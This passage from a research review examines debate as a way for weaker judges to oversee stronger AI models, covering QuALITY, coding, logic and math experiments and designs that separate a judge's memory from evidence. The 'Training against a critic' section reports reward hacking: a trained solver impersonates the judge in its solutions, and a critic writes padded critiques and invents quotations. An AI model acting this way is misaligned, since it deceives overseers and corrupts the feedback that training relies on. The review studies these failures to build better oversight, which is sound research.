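Another way to remove the exchange is to stop after the opening speeches. Arnesen and colleagues trained a separate set of debaters for debates of one speech each, and the judge was as accurate as with two speeches each. Kenton and colleagues cut their debates from three rounds to one, found no significant effect, and report that Khan and colleagues found the same on QuALITY. Khan and colleagues also let human judges question the debaters between rounds, which did not improve accuracy either.

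Cutting the later rounds removes both rebuttals and new quotes. Accuracy did not fall, so neither seems to have helped much, unless the new quotes raised accuracy and misleading rebuttals lowered it by as much.

In the training experiment, debaters trained to give a single speech, with no rebuttal to follow, gave openings that helped the judge just as much as those of debaters trained with rebuttals. This also rules out a less direct benefit, that the prospect of a rebuttal might keep opening speeches honest even if the rebuttal itself adds nothing.

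A good rebuttal could still be useful. In one debate that Arnesen and colleagues print, the debaters disagree about whether a family is traveling as missionaries who want to colonize planets or to make money. One debater quotes a character's remark about making a hundred million dollars, and the opponent dismisses it as a "personal grievance". The opponent quotes a plan to have many babies, and the first debater calls this a "reproductive strategy" rather than colonization. Each accuses the other of misinterpretation. These replies look like refutations, but they give a judge who can't read the story little help in deciding who is right.

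### The same excerpts with and without arguments

Two experiments from 2022 kept the evidence fixed more strictly, without hiding the text. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi et al., 2022) reports the first, in which 14 hired writers defended correct and incorrect answers to QuALITY questions. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three excerpts from the story. The judges, 194 online workers, could see the entire story for 90 seconds, enough time to read perhaps 350 of its roughly 5,000 words at an ordinary speed. Clicking on an excerpt took the judge to its place in the story.

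About half of the questions had a wrong option that met both of the researchers' criteria for a plausible distractor. On these questions, judges who saw only the story scored 68.0%, those who also saw the excerpts scored 73.3%, and those who saw the excerpts and the arguments scored 71.7%. The excerpts raised scores by about 5 points. Adding arguments to the same excerpts did not help, and may have hurt slightly.

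A follow-up survey and an analysis of the arguments suggest why. Of 91 survey respondents, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them too misleading. Judges also tended to favor longer arguments. Ten extra words in an argument raised the chance that a judge would choose the answer it supported by about 1.2 percentage points, although arguments for correct answers were not longer than those for incorrect ones.

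One objection to this test is that judges who saw arguments had less time to study the same evidence. Two 500-character arguments take perhaps 45 seconds to read, which is half the time limit. In pilot runs, however, changing the limit from 60 to 120 seconds made almost no difference to judges who saw arguments.

The arguments were also independent of each other, and Parrish and colleagues thought that debate might need explicit replies. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues tested this in a second experiment, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), in which writers attacked the existing arguments and attached new excerpts. The judges, who were the better-performing half of a group of 32 freelancers, had up to five minutes for each judgment, with the full text available, and could abstain.

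With a weak incentive to abstain, judges who saw only the excerpts and the story were right 74.8% of the time. Judges who also saw the arguments were right 72.8% of the time, and 72.2% after reading the counter-arguments. Excluding abstentions, accuracy was about 81% without arguments and 78% with them. These differences are not statistically significant, and they disappeared when judges had a stronger incentive to abstain. Time pressure is a less convincing explanation here, since most judges in a pilot had enough time to read everything they wanted within the limit.

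### Human debaters and a hidden story

A year later, Michael and colleagues got a better result by hiding the story from the judges, who saw only the parts the debaters quoted. Judges could question the debaters and decide when to stop. They were right in 84% of the human debates and 74% of the human consultancies (p = 0.04). Prior knowledge can't have contributed much, because judges began 91% of the debates with a confidence between 45% and 55%.

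Judges did better in debates even though they saw less of the story, 3.5% on average compared with 5.8% in consultancies, so more evidence does not explain the 10-point difference either. But debate judges saw quotes from both sides rather than one. Michael and colleagues did not run a double consultancy, so we cannot tell how much the arguments contributed beyond the choice of quotes.

Michael and colleagues' result does not contradict the null results Parrish and colleagues reported in 2022, because the two studies used different baselines. Parrish and colleagues' baseline already included excerpts for both answers, and they tested what arguments add to those excerpts. Michael and colleagues' baseline had one adviser, so debate added an opponent's evidence as well as an opponent's arguments.

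The quality of the debaters mattered too. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, judges answered correctly 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy. Judges rated GPT-4's engagement with its opponent at 1.6 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.5 for human debaters. About 35% of the material GPT-4 quoted in debates repeated earlier quotes, compared with 3% for humans.

These results don't rule out some benefit from exchanges between skilled debaters. In a quarter of the human debates that judges got wrong, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. This is only limited evidence that later rounds help, because we don't know how often judges who stopped early were right.

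### Nine tasks, most with nothing hidden

Kenton and colleagues tested whether debate's success on QuALITY extends to other kinds of questions. Three of their nine tasks hid a text from the judge. On those tasks, debate helped every judge except the weakest, though never as much as reading the text did. On the other six, debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone.

Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 the most informative of the four judges, since the weakest judge probably could not follow the debates and the strongest was the same model as the debaters. Of these two, only GPT-3.5 gained significantly from debate when nothing was hidden from the judge. On the one task with images, which only the strongest model could judge, debate made no significant difference (p = 0.11). A judge's own knowledge can hide part of a real benefit, but these results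 give little evidence that the arguments added much.

Another experiment used a more realistic arrangement, in which a debater defended the answer it would have chosen itself and an opponent attacked it. The debater's choice was correct on 88% of the hidden-text questions. When the same model acted as a consultant without an opponent, judges accepted its choice about equally often whether it was right or wrong. With an opponent, judges rejected far more of the wrong choices, but also a few more of the right ones.

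Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how often the first answer is right. Suppose it is right in a share *p* of cases, and that an opponent makes the judge reject wrong answers more often by *y* and right answers more often by *x*. Accuracy then changes by

(1 − *p*)*y* − *px*.

At *p* = 0.88, the opponent helps only if *y* is more than seven times as large as *x*. On the hidden-text tasks, overall accuracy was lower with an opponent than without one. An opponent may still be valuable in training, where rewarding a wrong answer can do more damage than failing to reward a right one.

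Kenton and colleagues suspect that the weak results came partly from the judges having been trained to answer questions and not to judge debates. In *GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates*, George, Reppert and Stuhlmüller (2024) trained one copy of GPT-3.5 to answer 500 questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and another to judge debates between copies of GPT-4o on the same questions. The copy that judged debates was more accurate on new questions, but this advantage disappeared when GPT-4o was the judge. The result suggests that a weaker model can learn to use a stronger one's arguments even when no text is hidden from the judge, although a judge trained on the correct answers could also learn to recognize how a model sounds when it defends a wrong answer.

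### Is the hidden text a special case?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had already raised the problem in a comment on Khan and colleagues' paper. Greenblatt argued that hidden-text debate on QuALITY is a narrow case because it assumes that judges are as intelligent as the debaters and only know less. There were also negative results in other settings. Greenblatt thought readers should conclude that the researchers had found a case where debate works, rather than that they had chosen an interesting task and then found that debate worked on it. In Greenblatt's view, a more natural test would use physics questions and a weaker judge, and compare debate with letting the judge solve the problem alone.

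Valentine, answering for the team, largely agreed and promised to qualify the paper's abstract. Both thought the models of the time made Greenblatt's test difficult, because a judge needed to be about as capable as GPT-4 to follow a debate, and such a judge was too close in ability to the best available debaters. Valentine defended hidden information as a good setup for the time being, but would think less of debate if GPT-5 debaters could not improve a GPT-4 judge's answers with nothing hidden, on tasks where GPT-5 was much better than GPT-4.

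Greenblatt's description fits the 2024 evidence well. The 2026 experiments come closer to the proposed test because their judges are weaker than the debaters and can see the whole problem.

### A critic for answers in full view

Elasky and colleagues gave judges 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a model has to infer a rule from example grids. A stronger model, the proposer, wrote an answer and argued for it. A copy of that model, the critic, then agreed or disagreed with the answer and gave reasons. The judge saw the problem, the answer and both models' speeches, and decided whether the answer was correct. The consultancy condition had no critic. The proposer defended its own answer, unlike the consultants in most earlier studies.

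They measured performance by macro-F1, because a judge who accepts everything can have high accuracy when most answers are right. F1 for the class "correct" is

F1 = 2*h* / (2*h* + *f* + *m*),

where *h* is the number of correct answers the judge accepts, *f* the number of incorrect answers it accepts, and *m* the number of correct answers it rejects. F1 for the class "incorrect" follows the same formula with the roles reversed, and macro-F1 is the plain average of the two. If 70 of 100 answers are right and the judge accepts them all, its accuracy is 70%. Its F1 is 82% for correct answers but 0 for incorrect ones, so its macro-F1 is only 41%.

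The table shows the gain from debate over consultancy in macro-F1 points. The last two columns show how often judges who reached the right verdict had checked the work.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain | Checked in consultancy | Checked in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
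| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The first three gains are statistically significant and the last two are not. A simpler judge prompt improved the consultancy score and shrank the first gain to 7.3 points, so the robust range is about 7 to 16 points. In the three successful pairings, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before.

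These gains come from criticism, since the critic had no hidden text to reveal. Adding more advocacy instead, in the form of a second independent consultant, did not close the gap with debate on the programming problems in the successful pairing. A second consultant helped a great deal in Arnesen and colleagues' experiment, but that consultant defended the opposite answer and brought quotes the judge had not seen.

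### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues think two conditions must hold for a critic to help. First, the critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. It is not enough for models to be generally better at checking answers than at producing them, because this was true in all five pairings, including the two where the critic did not help. In those two, the gpt-oss critic did slightly worse than a judge who saw only the problem and the answer, and the critic in the smaller Qwen pairing did 0.7 points better.

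Second, the judge has to check the criticism instead of taking the critic's word for it. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) describes a case where this worked. The task was to write a program that constructs a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number *s*. The proposer's program rejected only values of *s* below *n*. Without a critic, the judge tested the sample inputs and accepted the program. The critic pointed out that the smallest possible sum is 2*n* − 1, which occurs when all the other nodes are children of the root. The judge derived this bound itself and tried *n* = 3 and *s* = 3. The smallest possible sum is then 5, so no such tree exists, and the judge rejected the program.

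In a case that failed, the critic was also right. The proposer's program gave a wrong result for *n* = 0, and the critic named this input. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, drew up a table of checks and wrote that the program had a special rule for zero, which it did not. The judge dismissed the objection with high confidence, although reading the code would have confirmed the objection.

The tree example shows how an argument can help a judge who already has all the evidence. The judge could have worked out the bound alone but did not think to look for it. Once the critic stated it, the judge could check it easily. This is close to what Irving and colleagues hoped debate would do.

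The averages show less clearly whether the critic's reasons mattered. In the successful pairings, judges who saw a critic came within 3 points of the critic's own macro-F1, but a judge who only copied the critic's verdicts would match that score exactly. The high checking rates suggest that judges did more than copy, but these judges checked about as often without a critic.

Five pairings are also too few to establish the two conditions. The three successful pairings were the most capable, and the other two met neither condition. General ability could therefore explain the pattern, and no pairing combined a judge that checks carefully with a critic that has nothing to add.

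Rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the successful pairings, judges who saw only the answer and the critic's first speech reached the same verdict as judges of the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. This agrees with the QuALITY experiments, but here it can't be explained by later rounds merely bringing more quotes. One specific objection seems to have been enough, at least for judges willing to check it. Elasky and colleagues note that later speeches might still be useful in training.

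### Training against a critic

The August 2026 paper *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* tested the effect of criticism during training. Alice, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, solved mathematics problems about as hard as those on the AIME, an American school competition. Alice's reward depended on whether a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged the final answer correct. In the debate version, the model playing Alice also played Bob, who criticized the solution and received a higher reward when the judge rejected it.

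Without Bob, Alice learned to exploit the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained remarks impersonating the judge or Bob. The reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. With Bob, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without him, and stayed near its peak. Training on the true answers, which a real supervisor would not have, reached 77.3%. Debate therefore closed 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts alone and training on the true answers.

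The stability matters more than the modest gain in peak accuracy, because a developer without correct answers to test against can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop. Some of the stability may come from slower learning, since the debate version used a quarter of the learning rate and only half of each batch trained Alice to solve problems. But Alice's late solutions lacked the impersonation that appeared without Bob, the critic, which suggests that Bob changed what Alice learned as well as how quickly.

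Bob exploited the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, Bob wrote much longer critiques over time and won on almost every problem, because the judge favored long responses. The researchers conclude that "hacking the judge is probably the default result" of debate training unless something restrains the players. Limits of up to 150 words kept the game balanced, but they leave a critic less room to explain a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the judge, Bob often invented quotations from Alice's solution, and the judge was easily swayed even though it had the solution.

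In a further experiment, Bob learned to classify solutions correctly when the researchers rewarded it for doing so, but improved only slowly when they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too hard to change or too erratic. A more accurate critic therefore does not guarantee that the judge reaches the correct verdict, which supports Elasky and colleagues' second condition in a different setting.

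Math problems with a fixed final answer may also understate how much criticism can help a judge. In pilot debates, Elasky and colleagues found that models often reached the right answer through nonsensical steps, even on olympiad problems published only months earlier. A critic can then correctly point out a faulty step, and a judge who takes the criticism seriously may reject a correct answer.

### When the wrong side gives itself away

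Debate can also raise accuracy even when the judge has no evidence and does not weigh the arguments, because a model trained to be honest may concede a false answer or defend it so badly that the judge can tell it is false. Kenton and colleagues list this as a limitation of their study, and Khan and colleagues say it is unclear whether debate would work with deceptive models.

The effect appears in Michael and colleagues' results for GPT-4 consultants, where judges were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 defended a false answer but only 74% when it defended a true one. The pattern reversed with human consultants, who deceived the judge in 40% of the cases where they defended a false answer. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges caught GPT-4 in clumsy lies or got it to argue for the other side. In the mathematics study, a prompt told Alice to give wrong answers, and some solutions included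 the remark "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer".

Suppose that the model on the wrong side gives itself away in 40% of sessions and that the judge otherwise guesses. Its accuracy in debates is

0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 50% = 70%.

In consultancy, the model is assigned the wrong side in only half of the sessions. The judge scores 70% in those and 50% in the rest, or 60% overall. Debate then appears to add 20 points over guessing and 10 over consultancy, although all the judge learned from the arguments was that one debater had given up.

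In *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight*, a judge model with 70 billion parameters decided almost every debate correctly, even when it knew nothing about the subject and could not check any facts. Letting judges check a limited number of facts raised their error rate by up to 7.5 percentage points. True accounts may be more coherent, in which case arguments can be enough without evidence, but here too a debater that lies badly would produce the same scores.

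A model's reluctance to defend falsehoods may be useful to supervisors, but the benefit may shrink once training rewards critics for winning. Elasky and colleagues openly rely on this reluctance by letting the critic agree with the proposer, without rewarding it for winning. In the mathematics study, Bob often conceded early in training but rarely by the end, even when the prompt told Bob to confirm correct solutions.

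Concessions are less likely to explain the 4-point rise in the judge's accuracy during Arnesen and colleagues' training, because debaters that are learning to win should concede less often. Their debaters also learned to quote much more of the story, so better evidence is a more likely cause than better arguments.

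## Experimental designs that separate debate from leakage

The most direct way to find out whether a judge already knows an answer is to ask it the question before the debate. Researchers can also change the story so that remembering it no longer helps, or show the judge only part of the debate. Each design rules out only some explanations for a high score.

### Asking before and after

Most debate studies estimate what judges know from a separate blind condition, which gives an average but does not show which judges changed their minds. Carro and colleagues recorded each judge's answer and confidence before and after the debate. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, ten for each of ten scientific and technological developments they expected few people to know well. In each pair, one statement is true and the other is false but about as long and detailed. One pair concerns the supercomputer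 Frontier, which in 2022 became the first public exascale computer. The false statement calls it the first petascale computer, which would be a thousand times slower. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued over each pair for three rounds, without a hidden text.

The study had 507 human participants, but the rise in accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% comes from the 92 who read a debate and then answered the same question again. Nineteen of them switched from the false statement to the true one, and four switched the other way. In the consultancy condition, the consultants were persuasive whether or not they were right. Of the 80 participants, 34 changed their answers, 18 of them for the worse, so average accuracy hardly moved.

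People who are guessing may answer differently the second time even if they learn nothing in between. Because the debate group started below 50%, random second guesses would have raised its score a little. But if the 23 people who switched had been guessing again, about 13 or 14 of them should have switched to the correct answer and 9 or 10 away from it. Instead, 19 switched to the correct answer and 4 away from it, which suggests that the debates did more than prompt a second guess.

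Asking judges for an answer before the debate could also affect their verdict. A judge who has committed to an answer may be reluctant to abandon it, or may read the debate more closely to check it. In one variation, Carro and colleagues ended by asking 89 people about a different pair of statements on the same topic that they had not answered before. These people were right 58.4% of the time, almost the same as the 57.6% in the main condition. This is weak evidence that earlier answers did not lower judges' accuracy, because the margin of error for the difference is about 14 points and the debate had not directly addressed the new question.

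A cleaner test would ask only half of the judges for an answer before the debate, then compare the final verdicts of the two halves. This is easier with language models, since an experimenter can ask one copy of the model the question and show the debate to another. The experimenter then has a before-and-after comparison for every question, without an earlier answer influencing the second copy's verdict.

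Asking the judge the question before the debate does not detect cued recall, where the transcript reminds the judge of something it already knew. In one of Carro and colleagues' debates, about American policy on supersonic flight in the 1970s, a debater points out that Concorde entered commercial service in 1976. A reader who had said that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed might learn about Concorde from the debate, or might only be reminded of it. The reader's answers before and after the debate would not show which had happened.

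### A non-expert judge who starts at 85%

Carro and colleagues also gave the statements to five commercial language models. Without any instructions about what to believe, the models chose the true statement between 85% and 93% of the time before the debate. Only GPT-5.2 improved significantly after the debate, with 11 more correct verdicts out of 198 (p = 0.044). This result is somewhat uncertain because the verdicts come from about 100 pairs of statements, each judged twice with the order of the debaters swapped. Claude Sonnet 4 corrected 5 wrong answers but abandoned 17 right ones, about a tenth of those it had started with, though its drop in accuracy was not significant.

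The high starting scores show that a model can do well on topics that are obscure to people. The topics include images of black holes, planets around other stars and quantum computers, all widely covered online. Carro and colleagues chose judges that rank below the debaters on general benchmarks, but a lower-ranked model can still answer these particular questions correctly. They acknowledge that the facts were probably in the models' training data.

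The three small open models in the study had more room to improve, but all became less accurate after the debates. Only Gemma 3 4B's drop, from 72.3% to 47.5%, was significant. GPQA poses the same difficulty, since models with little knowledge also tend to be bad at following a debate.

One remedy is to keep only the questions that the judge gets wrong before the debate. But the judge will have missed some of these by chance, so its score would rise above zero if it guessed again. An experimenter who selects questions this way therefore needs a second blind test on the remaining questions.

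### Grouping judges by belief

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues recruited 34 judges with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 skeptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work. Before and after a debate or consultancy with GPT-4o, the judges decided whether specific claims were true. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy.

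Before the debates, mainstream judges were right 64.2% of the time and skeptics 62.0%, a smaller gap than their beliefs suggest. Someone can be wrong about vaccines in general and still know whether cloth masks filter particles as well as surgical ones. A judge's general beliefs are therefore a poor substitute for asking the judge about the specific claim.

The earlier answers also help to explain debate's 15-point lead over consultancy among mainstream judges. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9 points and consultancy lowered it by 7.5, so about half of the lead came from the drop under consultancy. In 140 sessions across both groups of judges, a consultant argued for the wrong answer to a judge who had started with the right one, and the judge switched in about half of them. Among skeptics, debate's lead was 4.7 points and not statistically significant.

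Two features of the study could favor debate regardless of what judges knew. Rahman and colleagues chose the 51 debate judges from people who had already judged consultancies, selecting for thoughtful engagement and clear reasoning, so the debate judges were more practiced and probably more careful than the consultancy judges. Random assignment would have avoided this. The debaters could also cite web sources, and accurate sources were much easier to find than misleading ones, so some of debate's gain may reflect better evidence on the true side.

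The final version of the paper adds human judgments of climate claims and reports that debate led consultancy by 4 to 10 percentage points across the two subjects. An earlier version tested language-model judges on 146 true climate claims and 37 false ones. A judge who called every claim true would be right about 80% of the time, so accuracy on this set means little unless the experimenter balances the claims or reports results for true and false claims separately.

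### Telling a model what to believe

Rahman and colleagues also gave GPT-4o judges the demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs of their human participants. These judges were right 78.5% of the time after debates in which the debaters knew the persona, compared with 69.8% for GPT-4o without a persona. A persona does not add to a model's medical knowledge, so something else must explain the improvement.

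The prompt may be part of the reason. It lists the persona's answers to 13 survey questions, and the researchers had matched the claims to those questions. For example, the prompt states whether the persona considers hydroxychloroquine an effective treatment, and one of the claims is that hydroxychloroquine consistently helps hospitalized patients. If the persona has accurate views, its prompt contains the answer to that claim. Even a skeptical persona's prompt includes a question that begins by stating what scientists say about the risk to children.

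A skeptical persona also leaves the model's knowledge intact. When Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false general belief, it chose the true statement only 13% of the time before the debate, compared with 85% without the instruction. Random guessing would have scored about 50%. The model was evidently playing a role, which makes later changes in its answers hard to interpret. Under the same kind of instruction, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% before debate to 20.2% after. The arguments may have persuaded it, or it may have partly dropped the role. The prompt allowed for both, because it told the judge to answer from the assigned perspective but to revise its view if the debate gave strong enough reasons.

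Carro and colleagues also tried to induce beliefs in the small open models by directly altering their internal activity. The models' answers matched the intended belief only 58% of the time, compared with 76% when the belief was in the prompt. A model that has never seen the facts would be a better stand-in for an ignorant supervisor than one that only acts as if it doesn't know them.

### Stories the judge cannot have read

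The surest way to keep a judge from answering from memory is to use stories written after its training ended. The QuALITY debate experiments described so far used the stories as published, but debate researchers could borrow several methods from studies of reading and memorization.

A new story may be easier or harder than an old one, so the two need to be comparable. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) measures how much of a book Llama 3.1 can reproduce. It pairs four books from the model's training data with later books by the same authors, such as Suzanne Collins's *The Hunger Games* with *Sunrise on the Reaping*, published in 2025. Debate researchers could have the same people write questions about both books in each pair. They would have to avoid sequels, because a model trained on the earlier books already has much information about the characters. They would also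 have to keep finding new books, since a 2025 novel may be in the training data of a 2026 judge.

A model may have seen even a recently published story. *ANIMASK* (2026), a study of role-play in story worlds, ran five tests on every story with each of six models. The models had to complete names, continue the text verbatim, identify the work from its first 300 words, predict the ending from the title and setup, and show whether they knew the story when given its title, author and place of publication. The ending test is especially useful for debate because it checks for memory of the plot. A sixth test could check for cued recall by showing the judge a few quotes from a debate and asking what else happens in the story.

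Filtering old questions takes less work. In *Evaluating Multimodal Narrative Understanding of Popular Hollywood Films* (2026), three leading models answered about 40% of the questions correctly from a film's title and year alone. The researchers dropped 151 of the 779 questions, starting with those that the most models had answered correctly, until average accuracy without the film fell to 25%, the level of random guessing. But such a filter is tailored only to the models used to build it, and it misses questions whose answers a judge would recall after reading a quote.

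### Renamed characters

Changing the names in a story should make it harder to recognize while leaving the plot intact. *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (2026), a study of whether models can detect false politeness, used two sets of new names for the characters in 170 scenes. Software checked that the replacements were reversible, and two language models checked that the meaning had not changed. On 508 questions, four of the five models tested lost 3.5 to 9.7 percentage points on average.

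Such a loss doesn't prove that a model had memorized the original. *CineSubBench* (2026), which tests models on film subtitles, also found lower scores after renaming, but notes that a new name can change how familiar the character is, how often the model has seen the name, and the name's gender cues and cultural associations. The choice of names therefore matters, and *Beyond Math* (2024) distinguishes placeholders such as "P0" from real names of the same or a different culture. *WHODUNIT* (2025) gave characters in detective novels the names of Harry Potter characters and Hollywood stars. Famous names can introduce another confound, since *Speak, Memory* (2023) found that when ChatGPT and GPT-4 filled in a missing name wrongly, they favored names from books they had memorized.

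A debate experiment could allow for these side effects by also renaming characters in stories that the judge cannot have read. If renaming lowers the judge's score by 3 points on these new stories and 10 on old ones, about 7 points of the drop on old stories are probably due to memory. The method would still miss some of the effect of memory, because a judge that reads about two children looking for uranium on a hike may recognize the story whatever their names are.

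### Edited plots

Editing the story so that the wrong option becomes correct would reveal more. In the story about Teena and Eddie, an editor could remove the prospecting and have Eddie explain isotopes on the hike instead of at dinner. A judge who remembers the published story would then choose the originally correct option, which is now wrong.

Suppose that memory decides a share *k* of the verdicts, always in favor of the original answer, and that the judge gets a share *d* of the other verdicts right. Accuracy is

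original story: *k* + (1 − *k*)*d*

edited story: (1 − *k*)*d*

Subtracting debate accuracy on the edited stories from debate accuracy on the original stories gives *k*, the share of verdicts decided by memory. Dividing accuracy on the edited stories by (1 − *k*) gives *d*, the accuracy that debate would produce without memory. For example, if debate accuracy is 82% on the original stories and 64% on the edited ones, *k* is 18% and *d* is 78%.

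This estimate includes anything the judge recalled while reading the transcript, which an estimate from the blind score alone does not. An experimenter can therefore measure cued recall by comparing *k* for blind judges with *k* for debate. The estimate also includes any general preference for the original answer, perhaps because it sounds more natural. New stories would help separate that preference from memory.

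Researchers have already edited texts in this way outside debate. *LastingBench* (2025) finds the passages in a long document that a question depends on, writes several versions that contradict the model's existing knowledge, and keeps the one that conflicts with it most. *COFFEQA* (2026) prompts a model to replace the old answer with a new one and leave everything else unchanged. That works for a short factual passage but is risky for a 5,000-word story, because later scenes may still depend on the original event. A debater could quote those scenes in support of the old answer, and the software would verify the quotes. A story therefore needs a careful human editor, and new readers have to confirm that the question has one clear answer in the edited version.

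The debaters may remember the original too. If one quotes a line that the editor removed, the software will mark the quote unverified, so these quotes are worth counting.

Models may also rely on their memory over the text in front of them. In *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), language models were told to grade answers against a reference answer that researchers had changed. The models often graded by their own knowledge instead, but this problem almost disappeared when the changed reference agreed with that knowledge. In an edited-story debate, a judge like this might reject good quotes. Its raw score would then understate how well debate works for a judge who has never read the story, which is why the calculation separates *d* from *k*.

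### Hiding the answer key

*Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (Cao and Zhao, 2025) proposes turning existing question sets into debates as a defense against contamination. The answer options are removed, and one debater defends the official answer while the other must propose and defend an alternative. A judge who does not receive the official answer reads two to five rounds and picks a winner. Every model plays both roles against every other model, and its score is its number of wins.

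Their aim is to compare debaters, and their main test is whether memorizing answers helps a debater win. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 50 test questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, which raised its accuracy on those questions from 50% to 82%. The trained model won only 46% of its debates against the original. With 100 debates, this is not clearly worse than an even result, but it suggests that remembering an answer doesn't help a model argue for it.

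A judge that has memorized the answer can pick the correct side without the debate, even if the official answer is withheld from its prompt. GPT-4o, the main judge, had answered 72% of the same 50 questions correctly in an ordinary test, so it could probably have done this in many of the debates.

In one of Cao and Zhao's experiments, Mistral 7B, as judge, repeatedly failed to give its verdict in the required format, and the software then awarded the win to the defender of the official answer. This accidentally produced nearly the same results as a judge that always sided with the official answer. The four debaters finished with 150, 151, 150 and 149 wins. Such a judge is useless for ranking debaters, because each of them defends the official answer equally often. But in an experiment that measures judge accuracy, the same verdicts would have been almost 100% correct.

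*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) argues that researchers cannot attribute changed verdicts to deliberation without records of how the software read each verdict and what it did when it could not read one. Debate studies should report how often the software failed to read a verdict and which verdict it assigned by default.

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) proposes measuring how much a protocol rewards truthful agents over deceptive ones, instead of judge accuracy. This measure needs the same controls, because a judge who remembers the answers will also reward the truthful agent.

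A judge who remembers the final answer can reject a flawed solution without knowing where it goes wrong, so asking the judge what is wrong with the losing side's case is more informative than asking only for a verdict. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2026) provides solutions to difficult problems, including GPQA Diamond questions, with experts' notes on the errors in them. Comparing the judge's explanation with these notes would show whether the judge had found the error. This would not prove that the debate helped, since a capable judge might find the error alone. Giving the same problem to a judge who sees the solution but no debate would show whether it did.

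### A worked audit

Several of these designs could be combined in one hidden-text experiment. For example, an experimenter has 400 two-option questions about old stories and a language-model judge that starts each question in a fresh session. The experimenter deletes the arguments from the finished debates to create the quotes-only condition, and deletes the quotes to create the arguments-only condition. This keeps the quotes identical, whereas in Khan and colleagues' ablation the debaters wrote a new version for each condition.

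All the scores in the table are invented. The first three columns show the scores to expect if memory, evidence or argument explained nearly all of the judge's success. The last column shows a mixed result, which is more likely in practice.

| What the judge receives | Mostly memory | Mostly evidence | Mostly argument | Mixed result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and options only (blind judge) | 60% | 50% | 50% | 56% |
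| Whole story (judge with the text) | 95% | 95% | 95% | 94% |
| Quotes only | 80% | 82% | 62% | 78% |
| Arguments only | 78% | 56% | 66% | 62% |
| Double consultancy | 81% | 81% | 68% | 79% |
| Full debate | 82% | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| Edited story, blind judge | 40% | 50% | 50% | 44% |
| Edited story, full debate | 22% | 82% | 82% | 64% |

Full debate scores 82% in every column, so that figure alone cannot distinguish the explanations.

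A blind score well above 50% points to memory or good guessing. In the memory column it is only 60%, because most of the recall happens after the judge reads the transcript. This recall becomes visible with the edited stories, where debate accuracy falls to 22% because the judge keeps choosing answers that were right in the published version. If evidence or argument had produced the original 82%, accuracy would stay about the same after the edit.

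Giving the judge the text mainly tests whether the questions are answerable, and the judge's score is similar in every column. This condition is also useful for the edited stories, because a low score there would mean that the editing had left the answer unclear or that the judge had answered from memory instead of the text.

If the judge is nearly as accurate with only the quotes as with the full debate, this suggests that the accuracy comes from the evidence, provided that the edited stories have ruled out memory. Much lower accuracy with only the quotes suggests that the arguments contribute. The arguments-only condition is harder to interpret. A score well above the blind score may mean that the judge reasoned well about the arguments, but the score would also rise if a debater gave up on a false answer or if a plot summary reminded the judge of the story.

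If double consultancy scores well below full debate, as in the argument column, the debaters' replies to each other probably matter. The experimenter still has to check whether the debaters found better quotes than the consultants, because that would produce the same difference.

In the mixed result, the blind scores on the original and edited stories differ by 12 points and the debate scores by 18. This implies that the judge relied on memory for about 12% of the blind verdicts and 18% of the debate verdicts, and the extra 6 points suggest cued recall. A judge with no memory of the stories would have scored 78% after debate, a gain of 28 points over guessing. The measured gain is close to that, at 26 points (from 56% to 82%), because the effects of prior knowledge and cued recall nearly cancel out.

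Most of the remaining benefit comes from evidence, since the quotes alone give 78% accuracy. Adding the arguments raises accuracy by 4 points, and full debate beats double consultancy by 3, but neither difference is clearly more than chance. If two conditions lead to different results on 15% of the questions, the margin of error for the difference between them is about 4 points with 400 questions. Reducing it to 2 points would take about 1,400 questions. The comparison between quotes and full debate does not need the edited stories, which are the expensive part of the audit, so the experimenter can run it on many more questions than the rest.
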